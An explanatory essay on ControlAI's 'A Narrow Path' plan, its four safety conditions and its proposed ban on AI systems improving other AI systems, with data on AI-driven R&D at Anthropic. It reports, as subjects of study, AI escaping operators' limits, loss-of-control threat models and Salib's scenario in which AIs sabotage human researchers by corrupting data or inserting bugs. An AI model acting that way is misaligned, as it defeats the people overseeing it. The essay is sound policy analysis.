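# A Narrow Path: ControlAI's plan and its ban on AI self-improvement

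## The plan, its authors and its reasoning

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024. It proposes laws and international institutions that would stop anyone, for at least 20 years, from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people across a general range of tasks. Its rules include a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. The plan would not halt AI in general, and its last phase describes a future in which AI does a large share of human work under human control.

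ControlAI is a non-profit that drafts bills, briefs politicians, makes videos and runs campaigns about the risks of AI. According to its *About Us* page, it operates in Britain as a company limited by guarantee and in the United States as a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may lobby. Andrea Miotti founded and runs it.

Different versions of the plan credit different authors. ControlAI published it in its newsletter on 2 October 2024 under the organisation's name alone, according to an archived index in Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI News*. Five days later, Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) signed the version of *A Narrow Path* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for people worried about AI risk. The usernames belong to Dave Kasten and Tolga Bilge. ControlAI's staff page lists Bilge as a policy researcher but does not list Kasten. David Wood, who chaired a webinar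 about the plan that November, names Miotti as lead author in *The Narrow Path – questions and answers* (2024), on the blog dw2.

The plan is aimed first at policymakers, but Miotti also wants mathematicians, economists and chip designers to work on its unsolved parts. He describes the document as a first attempt, which the group wrote after looking for a global plan against extinction from AI and finding none. He gave this account in an October 2024 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, which is also the fullest explanation of the reasoning behind the rules.

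### Superintelligence, training and self-improvement

In the interview Miotti describes superintelligence as AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and in many cases perhaps smarter than all humans combined. ControlAI has since used both thresholds. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which presents its later campaign to bring the measures to lawmakers, uses the higher one, referring to systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". A ControlAI brief on national regulation uses the lower one and would forbid any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. A system somewhat better than a good professional at most office work would break the brief's rule but fall far short of the campaign's definition. A ban has to use the lower threshold because, on ControlAI's own account, waiting until a system met the higher one would lead to human extinction.

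Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the level just below superintelligence. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* define it as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. *The Problem*, an essay on extinction risk, argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead to superintelligence quickly.

The way developers make these systems helps explain why ControlAI thinks nobody understands them. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a huge formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At the start the weights are random and the output is noise. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If w stands for the weights and L(w) for the error, each step replaces w with w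 − η∇L(w). Here ∇L(w), the gradient, is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After very many such steps, the model can write essays and computer programs.

Engineers choose the general shape of the formula, the data and the amount of computing power. They do not write the rules the finished model uses to translate a sentence or find a bug, and they mostly cannot work out those rules from its weights. ControlAI coined the term "found systems" for AI produced this way, and its ban on AI improving AI depends on the term.

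A later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts the weights again to favour answers that people rate highly. Miotti compares it to raising an animal that one doesn't really understand, with sweets for good behaviour and a stick for bad. The animal may behave well in the house, but nobody knows how it will behave elsewhere.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Miotti fears this loop because a machine as competent as a person could also do AI research, and much faster. Past that point, Miotti expects an "intelligence explosion" that no human could follow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a more gradual process, in which gains compound across models, tools and the software that connects AI agents. It also notes that there is no agreement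 on which signals should trigger a pause. Gradual self-improvement is in some ways harder to ban, because there is no obvious moment when it begins.

### Three phases and four conditions

Phase 0 of ControlAI's plan, Safety, consists of laws and institutions that ControlAI wants each country to set up at home immediately. Its goal is to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, is meant to keep those measures in place. Miotti expects that rival states, rival companies and rogue actors would otherwise weaken them, so this phase adds an international oversight system with a monitoring commission and a joint laboratory. The goal of Phase 2, Flourishing, is "transformative AI" that is powerful enough to automate work and speed up science but is still a tool. Reaching it requires what Miotti calls a mature science of intelligence, including a way to measure intelligence as a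 thermometer measures temperature.

At Wood's webinar, an audience member asked whether Phase 1 could wait, since one or two states or people might control the most powerful AI, and through it the world, before Phase 0 was complete. Robert Whitfield, a panellist who chairs the One World Trust's trustees, answered that he did not think the plan ruled out overlap between the phases, but that stopping the advance towards AGI had to come first. Wood has a related worry about Phase 2. On his blog, he calls for urgent work on the science of intelligence, because AI systems sometimes develop new abilities without warning and inspectors would need to anticipate them. This seems right, since a regulator in Phase 0 would already need some of the measuring tools that the plan's headline goals place in Phase 2.

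Phase 0 rests on four safety conditions:

- No AIs improving AIs. In Wood's list of the plan's headings, this covers both the development and the use of AIs that improve other AIs "at machine speed".
- No environmental breakout, which means that no AI may be capable of getting outside the virtual or physical limits that its operators set.
- No unbounded AIs. Before deployment, a developer must be able to show what a system will and will not do in areas of concern, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A structured argument of this sort, backed by evidence, is a safety case.
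- A limit on general intelligence. The plan enforces it through licences for training, for computing power and for applications.

ControlAI kept all four in its later brief but restated the limit on general intelligence as a flat prohibition, "No Superintelligent AIs". The prohibition is easier to explain to a member of parliament but harder to apply, because there is no agreed test for whether a system is superintelligent.

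### Why the conditions come as a set

The argument starts from the fact that several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and spending tens of billions of dollars on it, without a theory that predicts what a given amount of data and computing power will produce. Developers do have scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past results that relate a model's size, data and computing power to its average error. When Gus Docker, the podcast's host, asked why these were not enough, Miotti answered that they are observations with no underlying theory. A developer can use them to predict that ten times the computing power will give a stronger model, but not at what point that model will start to write code as well as a professional or persuade people to do things.

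No one knows how to control superintelligence. Miotti says that even the AI companies do not expect human feedback to work on it. If one company did find a method, it could not make its competitors or a laboratory in another country use it. ControlAI therefore treats the problem as political as well as technical.

Docker's best objection was that engineers built steam engines before physicists could explain them, and learned from the ones that failed, so it wasn't clear why AI should need a theory first. Miotti replied that other people can learn from a tragedy like a factory explosion or a plane crash, but an accident with superintelligence might leave no one to learn from it. The makers of the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, but they at least had a theory they could use to calculate whether it would.

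A Narrow Path proposes the four conditions instead of a single limit on intelligence because, according to Miotti, nobody can measure intelligence. Miotti says the simple solution would otherwise be to find the level at which AI becomes uncontrollable, subtract a safety margin as bridge builders do, and forbid everything above that limit.

If a government limited only the computing power used in training, a model under the limit might design a better training method, and the next model would then be much more capable on the same computing power. Human researchers have already found such improvements. Miotti points to the Chinchilla scaling laws, a revised recipe for dividing computing power between a model's size and its data, which greatly improved performance without extra computation. A limit on intelligence therefore needs a ban on AI improving AI. Both rules fail if a model can escape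 from the machine where its operators put it. The plan also forbids unbounded AI, because an inspector cannot certify that a model lacks the skill to escape or to improve other models if its own developer does not know what it can do. These rules in turn depend on the limit on general intelligence, since without it developers would sooner or later produce a system good enough at AI research to strain all of them.

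The argument for the four conditions holds up well as engineering logic. It shows that each condition is necessary, but not that the four together are sufficient. Miotti and colleagues say the conditions "must be satisfied", but they also expect the Phase 0 measures, if governments carry them out correctly, to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. That larger claim depends on how well enforcement works, which the argument cannot establish.

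The argument is weaker on the size of the danger. In the interview, Miotti says at one point that a rush to superintelligence will kill everyone and at another that it is quite likely to. The stronger statement conflicts with the opening premise, because if nobody can predict what superintelligence would do, nobody can be certain that it would be lethal. But the plan doesn't depend on certainty. *The Problem* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion as putting the existential threat at more than 50%. No regulator would license a power station that had a 10% chance of destroying its city. Someone who puts the risk a thousand times lower, or who expects AI to fail in small and correctable ways long before it fails in a large one, has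 good reason to reject the argument at this step, and nothing in the four conditions answers that objection.

### Twenty years, and three to fifteen

Docker asked why 20 years and not five or 50. Miotti called the number a "forcing function" because policy proposals tend to be vague, and with a specific number, their writers have to check whether all the measures, once in force, would hold for that long. He compared this to working through a mathematical proof, rather than having a general feeling that something will help on the margin.

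The figure of 20 years is a judgement. Governments are slow, new institutions and sciences take time to develop, and people tend to underestimate how long complicated projects take. Miotti says he has met people who think 20 years is too long and others who think it is too short, and that those who know how institutions are built tend to think it is too short. Docker suggested that the honest answer was "as long as it takes" and that 20 years gave people a figure to rally around, and Miotti agreed.

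Gideon Daniel Giftson T reviewed all six of the plan's policies for a weekend research contest in June 2025. According to the entry's summary, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, he or she proposed supervision from chip manufacture onwards and a moratorium on general AI, but conceded that even with those additions nothing would guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. That is a negative answer to the question Miotti wanted people to ask, though a contest entry is weak evidence.

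Miotti insists that much would change during the 20 years. In the interview, he says that at current rates machines would take over the vast majority of labour even without superintelligence, and that schools and workplaces would look completely different within five to ten years. This is hard to reconcile with the plan's limit on general intelligence, because Miotti also says that AI as generally capable as a human is already "danger territory". The automation would therefore have to come from a great many narrow systems, each good at its own job. That may be possible, but the leading companies are taking a different approach.

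A Narrow Path estimated that superintelligence might arrive in three to 15 years. Miotti took the lower figure from a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The upper figure allows for the possibility that making models bigger stops working and progress continues more slowly through better algorithms. Miotti does not put much weight on either number, because even five to ten years is a tight deadline for governments.

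Counted from October 2024, the range runs from October 2027 to October 2039. Nobody has built superintelligence as of December 2026, so the estimate has not failed, but it is too early to test it. The early end of the range now looks more plausible. In 2025 ControlAI was already telling the US government that very powerful AI might arrive under the current administration, whose term ends in January 2029, and noted that the AI company Anthropic had said it would make the same point. In 2026 Miotti, in *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit serious security flaws in every major operating system without human help. Mythos is directly relevant to breakout, but it does not settle the date, because hacking is only one of the abilities that superintelligence would have.

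In 2024, ControlAI treated 2039 as roughly when superintelligence would arrive if the field hit trouble and nobody intervened. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed slowing AI research so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. *Introducing Plan A* describes the year-by-year scenario that goes with the proposal, in which America makes only good choices. These forecasters therefore treat almost the same date as a goal that requires deliberate delay. October 2027 is ten months away, and the early half of ControlAI's range now looks like the better guide.

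### A check of the introduction

One LessWrong reader checked each of the plan's opening factual claims for reasoning or a reliable source, and found that about half had one or the other.

The opening claim, that recent history shows people can create AI that rivals humanity, failed the reader's check. Its footnote led to a March 2023 magazine article whose author had given ChatGPT an IQ test and was impressed by its score of 155. The reader thought the claim was probably true but the source was a strange choice. ControlAI repeats the sentence, without the footnote, on its *About Us* page. Another claim relied on "reasonable" estimates but cited none. The reader could only guess at its basis and suggested an older forecast that companies might be willing to spend about $100 billion to create AGI, but noted that this might not buy enough computing power.

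The claim that experts and leaders acknowledge a risk of extinction proved mostly sound. Two open letters with many prominent signatories support it, as do statements by Altman, the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The reader objected to one item, a consultants' report that the plan had cited as evidence that the US government recognises the risk, because the report was far from showing that.

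The reader also accepted the claim that AI companies publicly call superintelligence a matter of "when" and not "if". A second commenter was more careful, and that commenter's verdict should stand because the claim was overstated. One of its two sources was an essay that a member of Anthropic's staff wrote in an explicitly personal capacity, and both sources were full of phrases like "could arrive".

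None of this damages the argument for the four conditions, which depends only on the premises that companies are trying to build superintelligence and that they might succeed. The first reader found the introduction about as careful as other writing in the AI policy debate and less careful than most LessWrong posts, and thought this was because it was meant to persuade.

### The charge of authoritarianism

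Docker objected on political grounds that international institutions that decide what everyone on earth may build are too authoritarian for many people to accept, and that some would rather run the risk of superintelligence.

Miotti answered that people already live under such rules and are glad of them. Nobody may build a nuclear bomb in the backyard or make a biological weapon, and few would call that totalitarian. Miotti accepts that there is a trade-off between speed and safety, but argues that if anyone may build a technology that can kill everyone, one reckless actor is enough to do it, and such a world will not last. The controls on nuclear weapons have many flaws, but humanity has survived under them.

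Miotti also replies that he shares the fear of global surveillance and sees it as a reason to act early. As long as dangerous AI requires enormous data centres, a government can watch a small number of buildings and leave everyone else alone. Once dangerous AI can run in every home, the only remaining ways to keep order are far more intrusive. On this view, libertarians who block modest controls today make harsh ones more likely later.

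The strength of the answer depends on the hardware. The comparison with the bomb works because plutonium is scarce and ordinary life does not require it. Advanced chips are also scarce for now, but vast numbers of people use what runs on them, and the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling as methods improve. Wood's blog includes, in its summary of the case against a pause, the point that better hardware and software will spread to more and more groups over time. Wood still prefers the pause, partly because monitoring may also improve. If monitoring does not keep up, a regime that begins by inspecting a few data centres could have to inspect a great many smaller ones well before its 20 years are over. Miotti's own reasoning about surveillance would then count against the plan.

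ControlAI's later *Designing the DIP* contrasts the group's open campaign among voters and lawmakers with what the group regards as other AI safety organisations' habit of quietly placing trusted people in companies and governments. ControlAI wants countries to pass the ban through their own legislatures and then agree to enforce it together. That is a fair answer to anyone who suspects a plot by a small elite. It is a weaker answer to someone who objects to the extent of the power involved, since a parliament can authorise intrusive inspections just as a dictator can.

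## The ban on AI systems improving AI systems

The plan's ban on AI systems that improve AI systems strongly affects how much ordinary work inspectors could examine. ControlAI has worded the ban in several ways, and the versions differ in what they forbid.

### Four wordings

David Wood, on dw2, lists the plan's heading as "Prohibit the development and use of AIs that improve other AIs (at machine speed)". In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti limits the rule to AI that developers have "grown" through training, so no grown AI may improve another grown AI. ControlAI's later brief on national regulation, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, says AI systems may not "improve or develop other AI systems", "particularly those not directly written by humans". A second list in the brief, of things the regulator should prohibit, has only "autonomous self-improvement".

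The plan's heading limits the ban by speed, while the interview limits it by how the AI was created. The word "particularly" in the brief makes the AI's origin an emphasis rather than a limit, so the ban also covers AI programs that people wrote by hand. It is also unclear whether "those" refers to the systems doing the improving or the systems being improved.

"Autonomous self-improvement" is much narrower. It would not cover an engineer asking a model to write code for its successor, because a person is directing the work and the model is not improving itself. Yet this is close to Miotti's clearest example of what the law should stop. The longer wording covers that case, but it mentions only "other" AI systems, so read literally it would not ban a model from retraining itself. A legislature would need both wordings to cover both cases.

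It is also unclear whether the offence is an ability or an act. The brief lists the rule among "prohibited capabilities", and the plan's heading covers developing such AIs as well as using them. Banning the ability would outlaw any model that writes good machine-learning code, even if its customers only use it to build websites, whereas banning the act would allow the model but forbid its developer from using it to work on the next one. In the interview, Miotti talks almost entirely about acts, such as what companies do with their models and what they should teach their employees. That reading is more workable, though it requires the regulator to know what goes on inside a company.

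### Found systems

Miotti says ControlAI worked hard to find a "really surgical" rule that would stop the most dangerous forms of AI improving AI without affecting ordinary software. The word "AI" was too broad because people use it for handwritten programs as well as large language models, so the group coined "found systems" for trained systems.

The term fits the mathematics of training, which a California State Assembly analysis also describes as an optimisation problem. In *AI is found, not designed*, Holly Elmore explains that the search for weights ends at a "minimum", where every available change would make the model worse. Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, compares the search to natural selection, which also works by small local steps and has no designer. A system's origin matters to ControlAI because an inspector can read a handwritten program but can learn very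 little from a list of weights.

With two kinds of software, there are four ways for one program to improve another:

| What does the improving | What it improves | Example | Status under Miotti's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten program | Handwritten program | A tool makes a payroll program run faster | Legal |
| Handwritten program | Found system | A training program adjusts a language model's weights | Legal |
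| Found system | Handwritten program | A language model fixes a bug in a payroll program | Legal |
| Found system | Found system | A language model writes and grades training data for its successor | Illegal |

Miotti expressly allows people to improve AI, and handwritten code to optimise other handwritten code. Handwritten programs that improve found systems also have to be legal, because training works by running such programs. Training also happens at machine speed, so speed alone cannot define the offence.

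A problem arises when a found system improves a handwritten program, because the program that trains a language model is itself handwritten. Suppose a model rewrites the training program so that it wastes less computation, and engineers then use the new version to train the next model. In the first step a found system improves a handwritten program, and in the second a handwritten program improves a found system. Each step is legal by itself, but together they let one model help build the next, so the ban can only work if a regulator looks at the whole chain.

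This is a realistic case. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which surveys routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, gives the examples of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model guides a search through possible programs and discovers new algorithms. These algorithms are readable code that no human wrote. The brief's phrase "not directly written by humans" clearly covers them, but "found by mathematical optimisation" does so only if a court decides that an automated search through programs counts as optimisation.

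The definition is too broad when both systems are found systems. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network to predict which answers people will like and use its scores to adjust the main model. This is a found system improving another found system at machine speed, and companies have used it for years to train chatbots to be polite. ControlAI presumably doesn't want to ban this, but the definition contains no exception for it.

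### Miotti's borderline cases

Docker asked about Nvidia using AI to design chips, and about an OpenAI researcher who has a language model write code and then uses that code to improve the company's systems. Miotti said that the plan does not cover chip design. He called the researcher's case "quite interesting" and approached it through two easier ones. He said that GPT-4 must not "considerably help" with the development of GPT-5, but that a company may use an AI tool to record and transcribe a meeting, even one about AI development.

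The researcher's code lies somewhere between these. Miotti says the danger rises as a company delegates more of the work to a machine it doesn't understand. He wants the law to forbid full recursive improvement by machines, and companies to have protocols against it and teach their staff that it is dangerous. Courts would settle the edge cases.

But the transcription tool is also a found system, and it does help the development team a little. It is exempt because its contribution is small, so the ban's scope depends on how "considerably" is defined. The share of code that a model writes is easy to count but misleading, because a model might write nearly all the routine code while people supply every idea, or it might write only 40 lines that halve the cost of training. The time saved is closer to what Miotti fears, but measuring it requires knowing how long GPT-5 would have taken to develop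 without GPT-4.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a better criterion. It defines improvement as recursive when the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. This can happen through people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres together, not only through one AI rewriting itself. More AI participation alone does not prove that it is happening. A ban using this criterion would allow an engineer to sometimes ask a model to find a bug, but would cover a company whose every model made the next one arrive sooner. The drawback is that the evidence takes at least two generations of models to appear, which is late for a prohibition.

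The borderline case, using current models to speed up the engineers who build future ones, was already normal practice when ControlAI published the plan. Miotti told Docker that Anthropic and OpenAI were doing this. He also remembered Altman saying that recursive self-improvement was so dangerous that OpenAI would never do it.

The exemption for chips is odd in principle, since *From AGI to ASI* lists AI-assisted hardware design among its examples of AI speeding up AI development. Miotti gave no reason for it, but a fair one is that the plan's licensing can catch progress from better chips. Licences are based on the number of operations, and better chips let a developer perform more of them. A better algorithm would not show up in that number, because it gets more ability out of the same number of operations.

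### Why ControlAI considers the rule necessary

Miotti says the ban is necessary for any safety regime. He fears an intelligence explosion in which AI systems improve AI systems at machine speed, people cannot keep up, and the improved systems get past whatever limits governments have set.

Speed is the most contested part of this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. The simplest version has one loop with two links. To use invented numbers, if AI that is 1% better raises research output by 0.5%, and 1% more research output makes AI 0.8% better, the product is 0.4. A first gain of 10% then leads to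 a second of 4% and a third of 1.6%, and the process fades out at a total gain of about 17%. With a product of 1.2, the gains would be 10%, 12%, 14.4% and so on, with no natural end.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the self-improvement loops existing in September 2026 were not strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger. The explosion Miotti fears had not begun two years after the interview. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish AI that gets better only at AI research benchmarks from AI that gets better at economically valuable tasks in general. A loop that improved AI only on research benchmarks would break ControlAI's rule without producing a superintelligence.

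The need for experiments may also slow AI self-improvement. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reports a stress test in which greater intelligence sped up discovery only where hypotheses were hard to test, and there each test took a minimum time that intelligence could not shorten. It concludes that the explosion in a superintelligent system's competence would be slow, because big experimental breakthroughs take months or years. This is more convincing for chemistry than for AI research, where an experiment is usually a computation in a data centre. Even an explosion that took two years would be very fast by the standards of governments. The stress test also found that compulsory waits for authorisation slow superintelligent agents more than they slow less capable ones, because superintelligent agents have less wasted time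 for a wait to overlap with. That is encouraging for ControlAI's licences, which work by making developers wait for approval.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026) considers the loop plausible now, given what current models can do in programming, mathematics and research, but argues that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about how it would turn out. This uncertainty seems a sounder basis for the rule than Miotti's confidence that the result would be a disaster, because supporters need only accept that a company starting the loop cannot say where it leads, without having to predict an explosion.

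People could not keep up with AI systems that build other AI systems. They already don't understand the models that people build, and handing the work to machines would mainly leave them less time to study each one. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it after training, and Miotti points out that they may still be discovering new abilities a year later. If a new generation appeared every few weeks, each would be obsolete before developers had finished testing it.

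Miotti's last step, that self-improvement nullifies every other defence, goes too far. Better software does not give a company more chips, and a model can become somewhat better at algebra without escaping human control. Self-improvement does undermine regulatory approval, because a regulator grants a licence or accepts a safety case for a particular model, not for its successor. It also weakens any threshold for computing power.

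Human researchers can also weaken such thresholds, and the plan leaves them free to try. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would restrict the research itself, whoever does it. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the human-invented design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress. If people kept up that pace for 20 years, the operations needed would fall by a factor of 7.2¹⁰, or roughly 370 million. The pace would probably not last, but even a thousandth of that reduction would make a fixed threshold useless.

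ControlAI's rule is less burdensome than the draft treaty's because it lets human researchers continue their work. It would slow the erosion of computing limits, perhaps by a lot, but could not stop it for 20 years.

### Whether AI systems would want to improve themselves

Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubts that the loop would start by itself. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, published the argument in May 2024, five months before the plan, so it is not a reply to ControlAI. The usual view is that an AI with almost any goal would try to become more capable, because capability helps with almost any goal. Salib answers that if people have reason to fear an AI that is smarter than they are and wants something different, then so does an AI that is considering whether to build a smarter one. (He uses words like "fear" and "want" as metaphors.)

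Salib's example is an AI that makes paper clips and considers building a better paper-clip maker. It can copy the formula that scored it in training, but the new system may still pursue a different goal, because training often produces a goal that is only close to the intended one. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys when keys were scarce. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. In the same way, the first paper-clip maker might have learned to value bending metal, and the second might learn to value casting it. The second would make more paper clips, but the first would regard it as a failure and a dangerous competitor.

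Whether an AI would notice the danger in time depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib works through all six possible orders. He thinks recognising the risk is easiest, since most people can follow the argument, while few can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. An AI would therefore see the danger before it could improve itself, and would hold off until it had solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off at about human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". A few such systems might cooperate to sabotage human researchers by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code.

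This argument is ingenious, but it requires an AI that has goals of its own and acts to protect them. A model that just does what engineers ask has no reason to refuse. Salib accepts this, and in a footnote he sets aside the possibility that people might improve AI using narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals. He calls that "a serious danger" and wants close scrutiny of any attempt to build such systems. Eric Drexler had already described a similar route in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, in which people automate the tasks of AI research across many systems and no single agent rewrites itself.

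Most of ControlAI's rule concerns improvement that people direct. OpenAI's staff decide whether GPT-4 helps to build GPT-5, and GPT-4's preferences don't affect that decision. Salib's argument therefore doesn't undermine the plan's rule and applies mainly to the brief's narrower phrase, "autonomous self-improvement". If he is right, that phrase forbids something that capable AI systems would usually avoid anyway. His point about sabotage supports the wider rule, since a company would be unwise to delegate research on new models to a system with a motive to spoil it.

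Salib also considers an AI upgrading its own hardware a limited and relatively low-risk kind of self-improvement, partly because the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing. This partly supports Miotti's exemption for chip design, although Nvidia, unlike Salib's AI, already has suppliers with factories.

### The objection under the launch post

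When Miotti and colleagues launched the plan on LessWrong, a commenter argued that this rule was not worth including. The commenter said it covered few threats that the rest of the plan would miss, or covered them ineffectively, and would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The commenter preferred a less burdensome plan that kept the other three conditions and relied more on reactive policy.

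The authors asked whether the commenter still found the rule too onerous after reading the policy that enforces it. They wrote that the definition of found systems limited the rule to a very small subset of AI activities and left most innocuous software alone. The commenter asked whether the definition didn't cover nearly all useful AI systems today, including ChatGPT, since these run on weights that gradient descent has found. If it did, the commenter replied, the rule was still fairly onerous.

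The objector is right about the definition. Almost everything people now call AI is a found system, and *A Narrow Path*'s description of found systems as a "very small subset" is hard to defend unless one counts a great deal of handwritten software as AI. But the ban does not cover every use of a found system. It burdens people who build or train AI, not a lawyer who drafts a contract with ChatGPT, because the lawyer isn't improving any AI.

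Many of those people are outside the big laboratories, however. In the interview, Miotti praises a narrow program that scans images for cancer as an example of AI whose limits a developer can know in advance. If a hospital used a language model to label the images that trained such a program, one found system would have improved another, and the hospital would have broken the rule. Although the definition separates trained software from handwritten software quite well, it does not separate dangerous software from harmless software, as a surgical rule would need to.

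The critic has the weaker case in claiming that the rule covers few extra threats. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes automated research inside AI companies as a recent practice and one of the leading ways people might lose control of AI. A developer's pre-deployment safety case could come too late to address this, because the company can use AI to improve AI before it releases anything. Automation may also speed up work on abilities more than work on safety, since a program can measure gains in coding skill far more easily than gains in honesty. The ban would be redundant only if a regulator could reliably measure general intelligence and enforce a limit on it, which nobody can do yet.

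The other objection, that the rule must be either too unpopular or too weak, has become harder to answer since 2024. If "considerably" means what Miotti's GPT-4 example suggests, leading companies would have to give up a way of working they now depend on. A law that forbids only autonomous self-improvement would let them continue as they are until the people involved had almost nothing left to do.

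ControlAI's brief applies its prohibitions below the computing thresholds as well, which makes sense for this rule. To spare the hospital, the ban could apply only when the system that benefits is large enough to need a training licence, with indirect help such as a rewritten training program also counted. But that would also exempt a developer who used AI-designed training methods to make a small model as capable as a large one.

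## What the self-improvement ban would cover in AI development today

When ControlAI published the plan in October 2024, engineers at the leading companies already had some help from AI. The ban was mainly meant to prevent what might follow, and the companies would have lost little by giving up that help. Even in February 2025, Anthropic's model Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By May 2026 the share was over 80%. If a legislature passed the same ban in December 2026, it would outlaw the way at least one leading company works.

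### How much of AI development AI now does

The highest figure comes from the securities filing Anthropic made in October 2026 before going public. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that September, as the news site Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Such counts are imprecise. When two outlets covered the same Anthropic paper in June, The Next Web put 80% in its headline, while The Decoder's headline was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, a level Anthropic reached in 2026. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the prediction after seven months and found that it had failed, although AI was perhaps writing most of Anthropic's code by then.

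A company's code also includes billing pages and phone apps, which the ban would not cover. Anthropic tried to measure only the relevant work. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the figure the same day. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so Claude was in effect helping to assess its own contribution. A regulator should not accept the estimate unchecked, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to check its numbers.

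METR, an outside non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 using internal data, staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia, a website that summarises the findings, METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. Its best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. Most of that came from AI helping researchers, because AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

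These numbers are the best available, but outsiders cannot check them properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep other developers from learning from it. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The pace only doubled, even though the amount of code per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level, according to the filing. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, partly explains the difference. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. For example, if writing code once took half of a project's time and now goes 45 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.96 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. At Anthropic, the slow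 part is now people reviewing the code, as The Decoder and The Next Web both report.

Researchers disagree about how much gains in staff productivity speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would require a gain in staff productivity about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold staff speedup would be enough. METR's later estimate fits Redwood's guess better, unless Anthropic's staff sped up enormously in the meantime.

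There is less evidence about OpenAI. A 2026 report on automated AI research by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic estimating that such research will be fully automated by 2028. These forecasts come from people with a commercial interest in AI, and they don't show how much of OpenAI's research AI does now.

### The ban at each stage of building a model

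If a company uses its current language model to help build a new one, whether it breaks the rule depends on which of ControlAI's wordings the legislature copies. Miotti's version forbids a found system (one produced by training) from considerably helping to develop another. The longer rule in ControlAI's brief says AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems, while the brief's shorter phrase covers only "autonomous self-improvement".

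| Stage | Miotti's version | The brief's longer rule | "Autonomous self-improvement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes training code | Forbids it if the help is considerable | Forbids it | Allows it while a person directs the work |
| A model writes training data | Forbids it | Forbids it | Allows it for another model; unclear for itself |
| A model grades outputs | Forbids it | Forbids it | Unclear |
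| Distillation | Forbids it | Forbids it | Allows it |
| A model designs experiments | Forbids it if the help is considerable | Unclear | Allows it while a person directs the work |
| A model does safety research | Allows tests; unclear on fixes | Allows tests; forbids fixes if read literally | Allows it while a person directs the work |

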